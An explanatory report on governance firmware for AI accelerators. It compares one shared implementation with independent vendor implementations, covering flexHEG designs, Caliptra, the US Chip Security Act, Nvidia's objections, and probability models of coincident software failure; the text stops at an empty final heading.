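# Governance firmware on AI chips: one shared implementation or independent ones for each vendor

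## Governance firmware and the choice between one implementation and several

Governance firmware is proposed low-level code that would run on AI chips, check their activity against a set of rules, and report or restrict any chip that breaks one. These chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which do most of the arithmetic behind AI models. Regulators are interested in them because few companies can make them and because their work can be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that developers report these figures themselves and no regulator can check them independently. Firmware on the chip could count the operations and, in stronger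 proposals, halt a training run that passes the limit.

Nobody has deployed governance firmware at scale. Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and rated the leading design "requires R&D", a label for ideas that look technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Chip makers are rolling out more modest measures. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use one of its software tools as a check on smuggling. Most of the evidence about how governance firmware will fail therefore has to come from other kinds of software.

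Chip vendors could all ship the same governance firmware, or each could write its own implementation to a common specification of what the code must do. Sharing one implementation creates a monoculture, in which a single bug could disable or unlock every chip on the same day. With separately developed implementations, an approach engineers call design diversity, fewer chips should fail together, but there is more code to check.

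### The flexHEG design

The most developed proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The concept came from David Dalrymple, a computer scientist better known as davidad. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) produced a first engineering sketch in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, and a three-part report for ARIA, a British research funding agency, followed in April 2025. The report's overview volume, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), proposes fitting each accelerator with a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure.

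The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose processor between the accelerator and the outside world. Instructions and data pass through it, so it can inspect them, encrypt what leaves, and stop a workload. The governance firmware is the code that runs on it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls a component in this position an interlock and favours putting it in the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre. An interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, which makes it easier to fit the same design to different vendors' chips. It could also use data from the accelerator's memory, built-in performance counters and power consumption, and an attacker faking a workload would have to keep all of these consistent.

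The secure enclosure protects the chip and the guarantee processor from physical interference. If its sensors detect a breach, it wipes the secret keys inside and can also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep these tamper circuits separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely. This separation matters for the choice between one implementation and several because it means a firmware bug could stop a chip but should not be able to destroy it. The enclosure does not protect against an attacker who exploits a bug through the network port, since that attack requires no physical access.

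Owners could use this system only for verification, with the guarantee processor signing certificates about what the chip has done and blocking nothing. A bug would then produce a false certificate or withhold a true one. If enforcement is on, a bug can stop machines from working or release them from their restrictions, so most of what follows concerns enforcement.

### One policy update, from signature to decision

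Suppose the parties to an agreement want to cap any single training run at 10²⁶ FLOP. The cap is a policy, an updatable set of rules that the firmware applies. Someone first has to put it into a form the chip can read. Petrie and Aarne distinguish between changing a parameter file within a fixed range, which might need only a small majority of approvers, and updating the whole system, which might need a supermajority.

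Design diversity means more work for the approvers if the cap is delivered inside the firmware. A digital signature covers the exact bytes of a file, so they must inspect and sign each vendor's separate build. A policy file in a common format needs only one set of signatures, however many vendors use it.

Next the approvers sign. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, imagine the approvers as major states or blocs, whose public keys go into the guarantee processor at assembly. Their basic configuration needs every approver's signature. The more general rule requires *k* valid signatures out of *n* approvers, and Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for it in a couple of dozen lines. The processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. It skips any signature from an unknown signer or one it has already counted, and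 tests the rest against the matching public keys. Once it has *k* valid signatures, it accepts the file. The most important detail is that it counts distinct signers, because otherwise any single approver could sign *k* times and rewrite the rules alone.

The signed file can reach the chip by any channel, including a one-way link into a facility that sends nothing out. How often to send a new file is undecided. Petrie and colleagues suggest every three months, while Dalrymple (2025), in the talk *flexHEG*, wanted policies that could change perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. A ten-minute cycle would spread mistakes as quickly as corrections.

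The chip's root of trust checks other code before it runs and proves the chip's identity. When firmware arrives, the root of trust rejects it if it lacks proper signatures. It also compares the firmware's version number with one in secure memory so that the owner cannot go back to an older, less restrictive version.

The policy engine, a program that reads the policy, then decides whether the chip may proceed. In Petrie and Aarne's design for a FLOP cap, each guarantee processor keeps a log with one line for each accelerator that has contributed to the data it holds. When data moves to another accelerator, the log is sent first. The receiving processor adds any accelerators missing from its own log and keeps the higher FLOP count for those already listed. The policy engine then adds up the counts, and the processor halts the work if the total has reached the cap of 10²⁶ and otherwise lets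 it continue.

The chip can also stop working because each update expires. If a new one doesn't arrive in time, the device locks down or drops to a baseline ruleset, a minimal set of permissions such as computing in small clusters. The baseline is less restrictive than a lockdown, but Petrie and colleagues warn that nobody could reliably force owners to update it, so a loophole in it might stay open.

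### False lockdown and missed violation

Governance firmware can fail by restricting a chip that has broken no rule (a false lockdown) or by letting a chip break a rule (a missed violation).

FLOP counting can produce either. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an accelerator that performs 2,000 operations and passes its result to a neighbour, which performs 1,000 more and sends the data back with a count of 3,000. An engine that keeps one running total adds 3,000 to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000. The true figure is 3,000. On a large cluster, where data goes back and forth constantly, that engine would hit the cap far too early and lock an innocent training run. For a missed violation, take an engine that sends its log before the data has finished streaming out. The accelerator can go on computing and alter the part that has yet to leave, and the receiver ends up with a count that is too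 low. (Their remedy is to declare some extra operations in advance and cut the stream if the accelerator exceeds them.)

Once the chips are in use, a false lockdown is obvious because it stops someone's computing job, but a missed violation may leave no trace, and the people most likely to find it have good reason not to report it. Owners who want to break a rule can also look for violations the firmware will miss. Where the firmware guesses the type of workload from general patterns, Petrie and Aarne expect determined owners to keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passes.

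### What vendors can share and what they can build apart

In practice, vendors would choose between one shared implementation and several independent ones at each layer of the system, rather than once for the whole system, and they could easily choose differently at different layers.

| Layer | An example of a fault | Would separately written policy engines help? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | It never says how to count data that returns to its source | Only if the teams fill the gap differently and somebody compares the results |
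| Policy file | The cap reads 10²⁵ where the approvers meant 10²⁶ | No. Every correct engine applies the wrong cap |
| Policy engine | A running total counts the same work twice | Yes, unless the other teams make the same slip |
| Cryptographic library (the code that checks signatures and encrypts data) | It accepts a forged signature | Not if the engines all use that library |
| Compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) | It drops a safety check that is present in the source | Not if the vendors all use that compiler |
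| Signing keys | A thief obtains enough keys to approve a policy | No |
| Processor design | A well-timed voltage glitch makes the chip skip a signature check | Not if the vendors build on the same design |

The mistaken policy file deserves the most attention because it is the easiest to overlook. Five vendors could each write a flawless engine, and all five engines would still lock the fleet at once if the approvers signed a file with the wrong number. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate systems fail from one shared cause. Update lifetimes create another, because, as Aarne and Petrie note, every device locks if the current update expires before the approvers agree on the next one. They propose letting some fraction of the approvers extend the old update's life, which is a sensible repair and does not depend on who wrote the engines.

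Some layers lend themselves to sharing. For the guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne point to open-source designs, and the flexHEG reports repeatedly mention OpenTitan and Caliptra, two public designs for a root of trust. If every vendor adopts Caliptra and then writes its own policy engine, the chips will check rules with different code but share a root of trust and any flaws in it. A shared compiler is even harder to notice. Petrie and colleagues in 2024 wanted chip owners to be able to compile updates from published source code, which would let an owner confirm that the signed file matches the source. That check would miss a fault in the compiler if the owner and the vendor use the same one.

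### Diversity across the fleet and redundancy inside a chip

Separately written engines can also be deployed in two ways. With diversity across the fleet, each chip runs one implementation, and chips from different vendors run different ones. With redundancy inside a chip, several implementations run side by side on the same device and check one another. One form of this is N-version programming, in which N separately written programs receive the same input and vote on the output.

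Aarne and Petrie sketch an on-chip arrangement for rival blocs that do not trust each other. Everything passes through two security processors, one from each bloc, built to the same specification, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor is then useless without a matching one in the other. They guess that this might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. The blocs would still share, and need to trust, the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs.

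Petrie and Aarne suggest using guarantee processors from several manufacturers, for example three, that run the same instructions and vote. This looks similar to having independent implementations but protects against less. The vote guards against a faulty or sabotaged processor, but not against a bug in the policy engine, because all the processors would have the same bug and produce the same wrong result.

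How the copies combine their answers decides which error becomes rarer. Say each engine wrongly locks a compliant chip in 1 case out of 1,000 and wrongly passes a violation in 1 out of 1,000, and say the engines err independently:

| Arrangement on one chip | False lockdowns | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| One engine | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two engines, lock if they differ | about 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
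| Three engines, majority vote | about 3 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 1,000,000 |

The two-bloc design therefore greatly reduces missed violations but doubles the number of false lockdowns. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) goes much further in the same direction, with thousands of "redundant and diverse" security blocks spread through one accelerator. By Ansari's account, each block controls a piece of essential logic, and a block whose allowance runs out introduces faults that make the chip useless. An attacker has to defeat a great many blocks, but the chip presumably works for an honest owner only if every block does.

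The table assumes more independence between implementations than is likely in practice. Classic experiments with N-version programming found that programmers who work separately can still make the same mistakes, and every shared mistake moves the real figures closer to those in the top row.

Using several implementations across the fleet doesn't change any of these numbers for an individual chip, so a customer whose vendor wrote a bad engine still gets a bad engine. It does change how many chips go wrong at the same time.

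### The case for one implementation, and for several

The main argument for a single implementation is that rival governments would have to trust the code, which requires expert review of every design choice. Such review is scarce and slow, so it makes sense to concentrate it on one program. That program might even be provably correct. Dalrymple cites HACMS, a project that the Pentagon's research agency ran from 2013 to 2017, as a demonstration that software can be free of exploitable bugs, and expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper. If one implementation can be proven correct, using unproven ones alongside it would add risk.

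Independent implementations are a liability because an attacker can pick the weakest. Aarne and Petrie observe that stealing a powerful model from the system may take only one compromised device. If five vendors' engines each have a 5% chance of containing a flaw the attacker could use, and the chances are independent, there is about a 23% chance that at least one does.

The argument for several implementations starts from doubt about the proof. A proof shows that code meets its specification, and it leaves the hardware and the keys where they were. Two months after that talk, the overview by Petrie and colleagues, with Dalrymple among its authors, called it implausible that anyone could justify trusting such mechanisms to be essentially flawless before widespread use. If a flaw is going to surface after deployment, what counts is how much of the fleet it takes with it. Separate engines also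 help to find flaws beforehand, through differential testing: engineers give all of them the same inputs and investigate every disagreement. (Vendors could get that benefit by writing three engines and shipping one, so it is only half an argument for diversity in the field.)

Aarne and Petrie use a small model to show why the size of a failure matters between states. Staying in an agreement is worth 1 to each of two blocs, winning an unrestricted race is worth *W*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability *c*, and otherwise the first bloc to break out wins with probability *p*, then breaking out is worthwhile only when *W*(1 − *c*)*p* is greater than 1. With *W* at 1.5 and *c* at 0.1, *p* has to exceed 0.74. A firmware flaw that frees one bloc's entire fleet while its rival's chips stay locked could push *p* that high, and they say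 this possibility may deter states from signing. Separate implementations would shrink the share of chips that any one flaw can free, provided each bloc's own fleet uses a mixture of them. A bloc that buys all its chips from one vendor would still depend on a single implementation, even if other blocs use different ones.

Whether using several implementations improves security therefore depends largely on how many chips an attacker must compromise. A mixed fleet makes it harder to break a limit on large training runs, because that takes a great many compromised accelerators. But it may make stealing a single model easier, because the attacker can target whichever implementation is weakest.

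## What chip-governance proposals say and what chip makers do

The flexHEG reports treat the choice between one implementation and several mainly as a problem of trust between governments. If states ever sign an agreement that chips enforce, Aarne and Petrie expect that an international body would need to settle on a standard design. It would probably begin with an interim standard based on existing technology, which they describe as better than nothing. For the permanent standard, the body could adapt existing designs, organise a new joint design, or have rival blocs build overlapping parts that check each other.

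### Adapting a design or starting again

Aarne and Petrie doubt that adapting the security modules vendors already sell would be secure enough, though it might seem the cheapest and fastest option. Vendors often tie these modules closely to their own CPUs and GPUs, so a government could not easily order a competitor to copy the security features alone. Vendors also design for commercial customers, who worry about weaker attackers than a hostile state, and they compromise on security testing to release chips quickly, which most buyers cannot detect.

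Open-source designs avoid much of this. Aarne and Petrie point to OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4 (an operating-system kernel), and note that governments could easily add to the small budgets of such projects. But a published design can still contain a planted weakness. People have suspected the National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, even though both were public. To address this, Aarne and Petrie propose an international review of every design choice.

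Some states may distrust any design that began in another country, however thorough the review, and may insist on developing a new one jointly. Designers in a joint project defend each choice against the alternatives as they make it, so a choice with no good technical reason should stand out early.

Aarne and Petrie think different components may need different development routes. Existing firmware, software and logical processor designs may be good enough, because experts can check them even if someone else wrote them. Physical defences are much harder to verify, so Aarne and Petrie lean towards a new joint design for the secure enclosure. Governance firmware is therefore among the parts for which they are most comfortable adapting one existing design. None of their routes has each vendor write its own policy engine to protect against ordinary bugs, and they include a second implementation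 only for cases where one side suspects the other of sabotage.

### Two processors that must agree

Governments already have such suspicions. The Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for Chinese data centres to comply with American export controls. Nvidia denied that any backdoor existed (CPO Magazine, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*), but a denial is of little use to a government that cannot inspect the design.

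Aarne and Petrie's two-bloc design is meant for this situation. A Chinese-built processor could sit beside an American one, and the device would lock if they disagreed. Each side might still distrust the shared enclosure, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting two enclosures, one built by each bloc. Countries outside both blocs could also rely on the device if they believed the blocs would not collude.

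They leave the details of the comparison for later work, and some look hard. For instance, two processors with different secret keys will produce different signatures on the same certificate, so the device would have to compare their decisions rather than their raw output. The device would also lock an honest owner's chip whenever the two teams had interpreted an unclear line of the specification differently.

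The cost may be tolerable. Aarne and Petrie's rise from 5% to 10% overhead is only an illustration, but on a hypothetical $30,000 accelerator it would add $1,500, or $150 million across 100,000 chips. Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase starts to be a significant burden at about 1–2% in typical scenarios, at 5% if regulations require it, and at 20% if there is high-level support. By that guess, the doubled design is too expensive for ordinary regulation and affordable for a treaty that governments badly want. (The 10% presumably leaves out the work of designing and reviewing a second processor.)

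Sabotage is a more serious problem. The second processor protects against a backdoor that lets a forbidden action through, but not against one that stops the chip, which a single manufacturer could build in alone. If the American processor gives a wrong output on a secret signal, the outputs no longer match and the Chinese owner's chip locks. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this danger in a footnote to their proposal for processors from several manufacturers. A majority vote among three processors could overrule one sabotaged processor, but the rivals would have to agree on who builds the third.

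Aarne and Petrie raise a similar concern about another arrangement, in which each bloc builds the secure enclosures for the other bloc's chips. The builder then has a strong incentive to make an enclosure that the user cannot open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend the idea to guarantee processors, because bloc A could plant a flaw and later use it to restrict bloc B's chips. That objection also applies to the matching processors.

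Petrie and Aarne also mention a cheaper kind of diversity that uses FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. If devices carry different arrangements of the same logic, a saboteur at the factory cannot know in advance which circuits to alter. Like voting among processors, this guards against tampering but not against a bug in the logic.

### The root of trust that vendors already share

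Competing chip makers have agreed to share one security component, the root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra at a summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs. Phoronix's *AMD, Google, Microsoft & NVIDIA Announce "Caliptra" Open-Source Root of Trust* described it as an open specification for future CPUs, GPUs, network controllers and storage devices. The CHIPS Alliance (2024), the consortium that hosts the project, now publishes the firmware and the source code for the circuits, and intends vendors to adopt both "as-is, without modification".

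The alliance's reasons are close to the general case for a single implementation. Vendors can reuse a finished design, avoid common mistakes and show outsiders what is in the chip. The alliance also wants to prevent "fragmentation in the implementation space", which is another name for design diversity. It kept the scope small so that competitors would agree, and the whole circuit takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre.

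When a chip starts, its boot code computes a hash of each piece of firmware and sends it to Caliptra. Caliptra stores the hashes and signs them with a key unique to the device. A remote computer can then compare the signed hashes with the expected values, and a regulator could use this comparison to check whether the chip is running the approved governance firmware. In its basic configuration, Caliptra does not handle updates or recovery for the rest of the chip, but version 2.0, published in July 2025, added a subsystem that can.

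| Part of an accelerator with Caliptra | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Root-of-trust circuits, including key storage and cryptographic hardware | Caliptra, identical for every vendor |
| Root-of-trust firmware | Caliptra, identical for every vendor |
| Checks on updates, and recovery from corrupted firmware | Caliptra's subsystem or a separate root of trust |
| Boot code and firmware for the rest of the chip | The vendor |
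| Physical layout and defences against voltage glitches | The vendor |
| Initialisation after manufacture, and security certification | The vendor |
| Policy engine | Nobody yet |

The division affects which attacks would work on every vendor's chips. A logical error in Caliptra's read-only memory would be the worst case, because fixing it would require making new chips. The CHIPS Alliance strongly recommends countermeasures against glitching attacks but leaves the physical ones to each vendor, so a voltage glitch that defeats one company's chip might fail on another's, even though both contain the same circuit design.

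Adoption in accelerators is less clear. Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server products. The CHIPS Alliance intends the design for accelerators as well as other devices, but gives CPUs top priority. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* said that cloud providers were increasingly embedding the design, but did not specify which AI chips used it.

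Public statements about AMD and Nvidia do not establish which accelerators contained Caliptra by late 2026. Converge Digest's *AMD's Mark Papermaster* listed support for Open Compute Project attestation among the features planned for AMD's MI400 GPU. That is a standard for reporting signed measurements, and a chip could meet it with a root of trust other than Caliptra. At the launch, AMD (2026) advertised "advanced security", which does not show whether the GPU contains Caliptra. Nvidia helped to found Caliptra and contributed to the specification, but that does not show that its GPUs contain it.

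Work on the shared design continues. In October 2026 the programme for a CHIPS Alliance (2026) event included a talk by lowRISC, Google, Microsoft and others on broader verification for Caliptra 2.2. Competing chip companies are evidently willing to share verification work, at least for a small component that does not distinguish their products.

### Firmware that only the vendor can change

Vendors share much less of the firmware above the root of trust. Each Nvidia GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 small processors based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. Some of them are used in the GPU System Processor, which Petrie and Aarne describe as having access to everything in the GPU, including its memory controllers. This access would make it a convenient place for a policy engine. Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security logic on these processors, but outside auditors would find it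 harder to check firmware on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated guarantee processor with a published design.

An outside body cannot write a common policy engine and install it on every vendor's chips, because accelerators with secure boot run only firmware that their manufacturers have signed. Each vendor would have to adapt the code to its own processors, test it and sign it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Firmware for existing chips could arrive much sooner, and it would probably be easiest for each vendor to write its own, whatever regulators would prefer.

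Two identical Nvidia GPUs could run different governance firmware if different cloud companies bought them. Petrie and Aarne would most like to put the guarantee processor in the network controller, and Amazon replaces the network controllers in Nvidia's NVL72 systems with its own. A regulator counting independent implementations would therefore have to look at who made the controller.

### The Chip Security Act

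Proposed American legislation is aimed at smuggling and would require far less of a chip than flexHEG. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, originally wanted rules both for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from booting, as Reuters reported in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act, which he and seven other lawmakers introduced in May 2025, concentrated on tracking. It would have required makers of AI chips to include location verification before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, noted that the draft avoided mandatory kill switches and postponed measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study.

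In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). The Act's Republican sponsor, Huizenga, then proposed similar text for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed the defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers might still add to the Senate's defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiations were continuing and that the final text was due in December (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

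Huizenga's amendment leaves the choice of mechanism to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could accept on-site audits, statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, location checks using pings, or anything else that shows with enough confidence that nobody has diverted the chip. The requirements could vary by region and company. So the law would not determine whether vendors share code or each write their own, and a vendor whose customers passed audits might need no new firmware.

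A ping check limits where a chip can be by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. Suppose a server in Singapore gets the reply after 10 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so at 5 milliseconds each way the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai. Delaying the reply does not help a smuggler, because it only enlarges the area where the chip might be, as an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner pointed out. The chip's root of trust also has to sign the reply, since otherwise a computer in Singapore could answer for a chip somewhere else.

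Separate firmware would not make these checks fully independent. Several vendors could use the same servers, and a fault there would affect all their chips, though it would not lock them. Under Huizenga's text, regulators could require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. The text allows reasonable time for repairs, and the chip could keep working in the meantime. The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence or physical changes to the hardware, but it does not forbid them either. Chips inside the United States are exempt.

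The department would have a year to impose the first requirements. Within two years it would also have to assess possible improvements, including how much it would cost to tamper with chips at scale. Shared firmware could lower that cost, because an attacker could reuse one exploit on every vendor's products. But the amendment doesn't require the department to compare shared code with separate implementations. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, calculated from the committee's version that any improved mechanisms could take another two years to become mandatory, or about four years in all.

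CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten more employees. It leaves out what vendors would spend on the mechanisms because it treats the mechanisms as conditions of an export licence, which do not count as federal mandates. The estimate therefore does not help compare shared and independent firmware either.

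### Nvidia's objections and its own software

The best-known objection from a chip maker is *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 blog post by David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer. He argues that kill switches and built-in backdoors create "single points of failure", while good security depends on several layers of protection, so that no one flaw can compromise or shut down a system. In his view, a switch wired into the chip would be a weakness that hackers would look for and the owner could not remove.

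Reber's main example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It preserved government access through key escrow, in which the authorities hold the means to recover users' keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access itself undermined public confidence.

Independent implementations would partly answer this objection, since they limit the damage from any one bug. But they would not have solved the problem with Clipper's escrowed keys, which every implementation would have needed. The keys that approve flexHEG's updates are a similar weakness, and requiring signatures from several approvers protects them more than independent implementations would. Reber's complaint about secret, permanent controls applies less to flexHEG, whose designers want published source code and updatable rules.

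His post also praises the industry's response to Spectre and Meltdown, two CPU flaws. Spectre affected processors that Intel, AMD and Arm had designed separately, so design diversity does not always prevent shared flaws.

Nvidia prefers monitoring software. In December 2025 it announced an opt-in service in which customers install an open-source program that reports on their GPUs but cannot change the GPUs' settings. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which cites Reuters, the service could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as looking up its IP address.

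Nvidia later released the product as Fleet Intelligence, which also checks whether anyone has tampered with a GPU's configuration. The program collects measurements signed by the GPU and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia produces when it builds the GPU's firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or on demand and work on the Vera Rubin and Blackwell generations. The older Hopper chips get only the monitoring.

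Nvidia's tool is a single implementation with a single verifier. If Nvidia's service wrongly failed every GPU, customers worldwide would see the error at once, but their chips would keep running. Reber's distinction between optional software and a built-in switch is sound on that point. It is weaker on consent because Nvidia plans to require the tool for some cloud companies outside the United States, as Martin reported.

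Supporters of the Chip Security Act have mostly answered a different objection, that location verification might not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that backs the bill, replied that Nvidia had called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also called it a catch-22 that trade associations want proof at global scale before they will accept a requirement to deploy anything. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for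 comment.

Supporters seem to be right about feasibility, since Nvidia already sells most of the pieces. But the two sides are often arguing about different devices. A working location check is no evidence that a remote off-switch would be safe, and the Center for AI Safety can fairly reply that the bill doesn't require any particular technology, including an off-switch.

Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. If all vendors used the same code for that check, one bug could keep all their new chips offline.

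## Probability models of why separately written programs fail together

Two or three policy engines on one chip bring their full benefit only if their errors are independent, and keeping the vendors' programmers apart isn't enough to ensure that. In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that programs written by teams that never communicate will still tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others.

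### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee imagine a population of all the programs that teams might write to a given specification. In their model, commissioning a policy engine means drawing one of these programs at random. An input, *x*, is one case the engine must decide, such as whether a training run with a particular log may continue. The difficulty function, θ(*x*), is the share of the population that fails on *x*.

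Inputs also arrive at random, each with a fixed frequency. A single program fails on input *x* with probability θ(*x*), so its overall chance of failure is the average of θ over all inputs, written E[θ].

Now draw two programs separately. For any given *x*, the failure of one tells us nothing about the other, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². This is the step that relies on the teams being isolated. Averaging over all inputs gives E[θ²], and since the variance of θ is defined as E[θ²] − E[θ]²:

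P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

If two programs failed independently, they would both fail with probability E[θ]². A variance is never negative, so on average they fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 1% of an engine's cases involve data that returns to the accelerator it came from. One team in ten gets these cases wrong, and no team gets anything else wrong. Then:

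- One engine fails in 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of cases, or 0.1%.
- Two engines fail together in 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of cases, or 0.01%.
- Independence would predict 0.001² = 0.000001, which is a hundred times too low.

The second engine has a 0.1% chance of getting a case wrong when we know nothing about the case. If the first engine failed on it, we know the case is hard, and the second engine's chance of failing rises to 10%.

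The gap depends on how much the difficulty varies between inputs, not on how high it is. If every team had a 10% chance of failing on every input, the engines would fail often but independently. Good software usually works on almost all inputs and fails on a few unusual ones, and Eckhardt and Lee point out that failures cannot be independent under that pattern.

The benefit of a second program can be much smaller than in this example. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an illustration with five inputs and four possible programs. A program drawn at random from these has a 60% chance of failing on one input and a 70% chance of failing on another. One program fails in 0.58% of cases and both programs in a pair fail in 0.37%, so the second program prevents about a third of the failures. If the programs failed independently, both would fail in 0.003%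 of cases.

These figures are averages over all the pairs that teams might write. A particular pair may share no failures or fail on exactly the same inputs. Nobody can measure θ for a real policy engine, since that would take a large number of separately written engines. A regulator therefore cannot use the model to calculate how reliable two engines are together, but the model does rule out multiplying their failure rates to get the answer.

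### What happens to a vote

Redundancy inside a chip is less effective when the same cases are hard for every engine. The table below gives errors per million cases for engines that each have a 0.1% error rate. In the last column, all the errors fall in the hardest 1% of cases, where each engine has a 10% chance of being wrong.

| Arrangement on one chip | Type of error | Independent errors | Errors in the hardest 1% |
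|---|---|---|---|
| One engine | Either type | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two engines, lock if they differ | Missed violation | 1 | 100 |
| Two engines, lock if they differ | False lockdown | about 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Three engines, majority vote | Either type | about 3 | 280 |

Voting still prevents 72% of errors, which may well be worthwhile, but it would prevent more than 99% if the engines failed independently. False lockdowns become slightly rarer in the two-engine design because the engines sometimes make the same mistake together, locking the chip once instead of twice.

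Eckhardt and Lee worked through a similar case in which the average program fails on about 0.02% of inputs. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent. They had little data and made up the difficulty values, so the 17 is only an illustration.

Adding engines can make a vote worse. If 60% of the population fails on an input, one engine is wrong 60% of the time and a majority of three is wrong 64.8% of the time. With enough engines, the majority is almost certain to be wrong. A misleading line in the specification could have this effect if most teams misread it in the same way.

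### Two methods with different blind spots

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all teams draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that assumption and let teams use different development methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and a covariance replaces the variance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

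The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. It is negative if A's hard inputs tend to be B's easy ones, in which case the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

A numerical example shows this by adding another hard kind of case, in which two logs reach an engine at the same moment. Returning data and simultaneous logs each make up 1% of cases. Every engine in the table still fails on 0.1% of cases overall.

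| Pair of engines | Failure rates on returning data | Failure rates on simultaneous logs | Both fail, per million cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from method A | 10% and 10% | 0% and 0% | 100 |
| A and B, with separate blind spots | 10% and 0% | 0% and 10% | 0 |
| A and B, with a slight overlap | 10% and 1% | 0% and 9% | 10 |

If the engines failed independently, they would fail together 1 time in a million. The pair with separate blind spots does so less often, but a slight overlap removes this advantage. If B's teams get returning data, A's blind spot, wrong just 1% of the time, the pair fails together ten times as often as independent engines would. To beat independence here, B has to do better in A's blind spot than it does on average. Littlewood and colleagues see no current way to justify assuming such a negative covariance in a real application. A more realistic reason to mix methods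 is that the overlapping pair still fails together only a tenth as often as two engines from method A.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) explain in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* that if difficulty does not vary for one of two safeguards, the covariance is exactly zero and the two fail independently, however the other one behaves. Random inspection would come close to this. Inspectors who examine a tenth of all training runs, and recognise every violation they see, miss 90% of violations. But they are equally likely to miss hard and easy cases, so a regulator could multiply their miss rate by an engine's to get the probability that both miss a violation.

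### What forced diversity would ask of chip vendors

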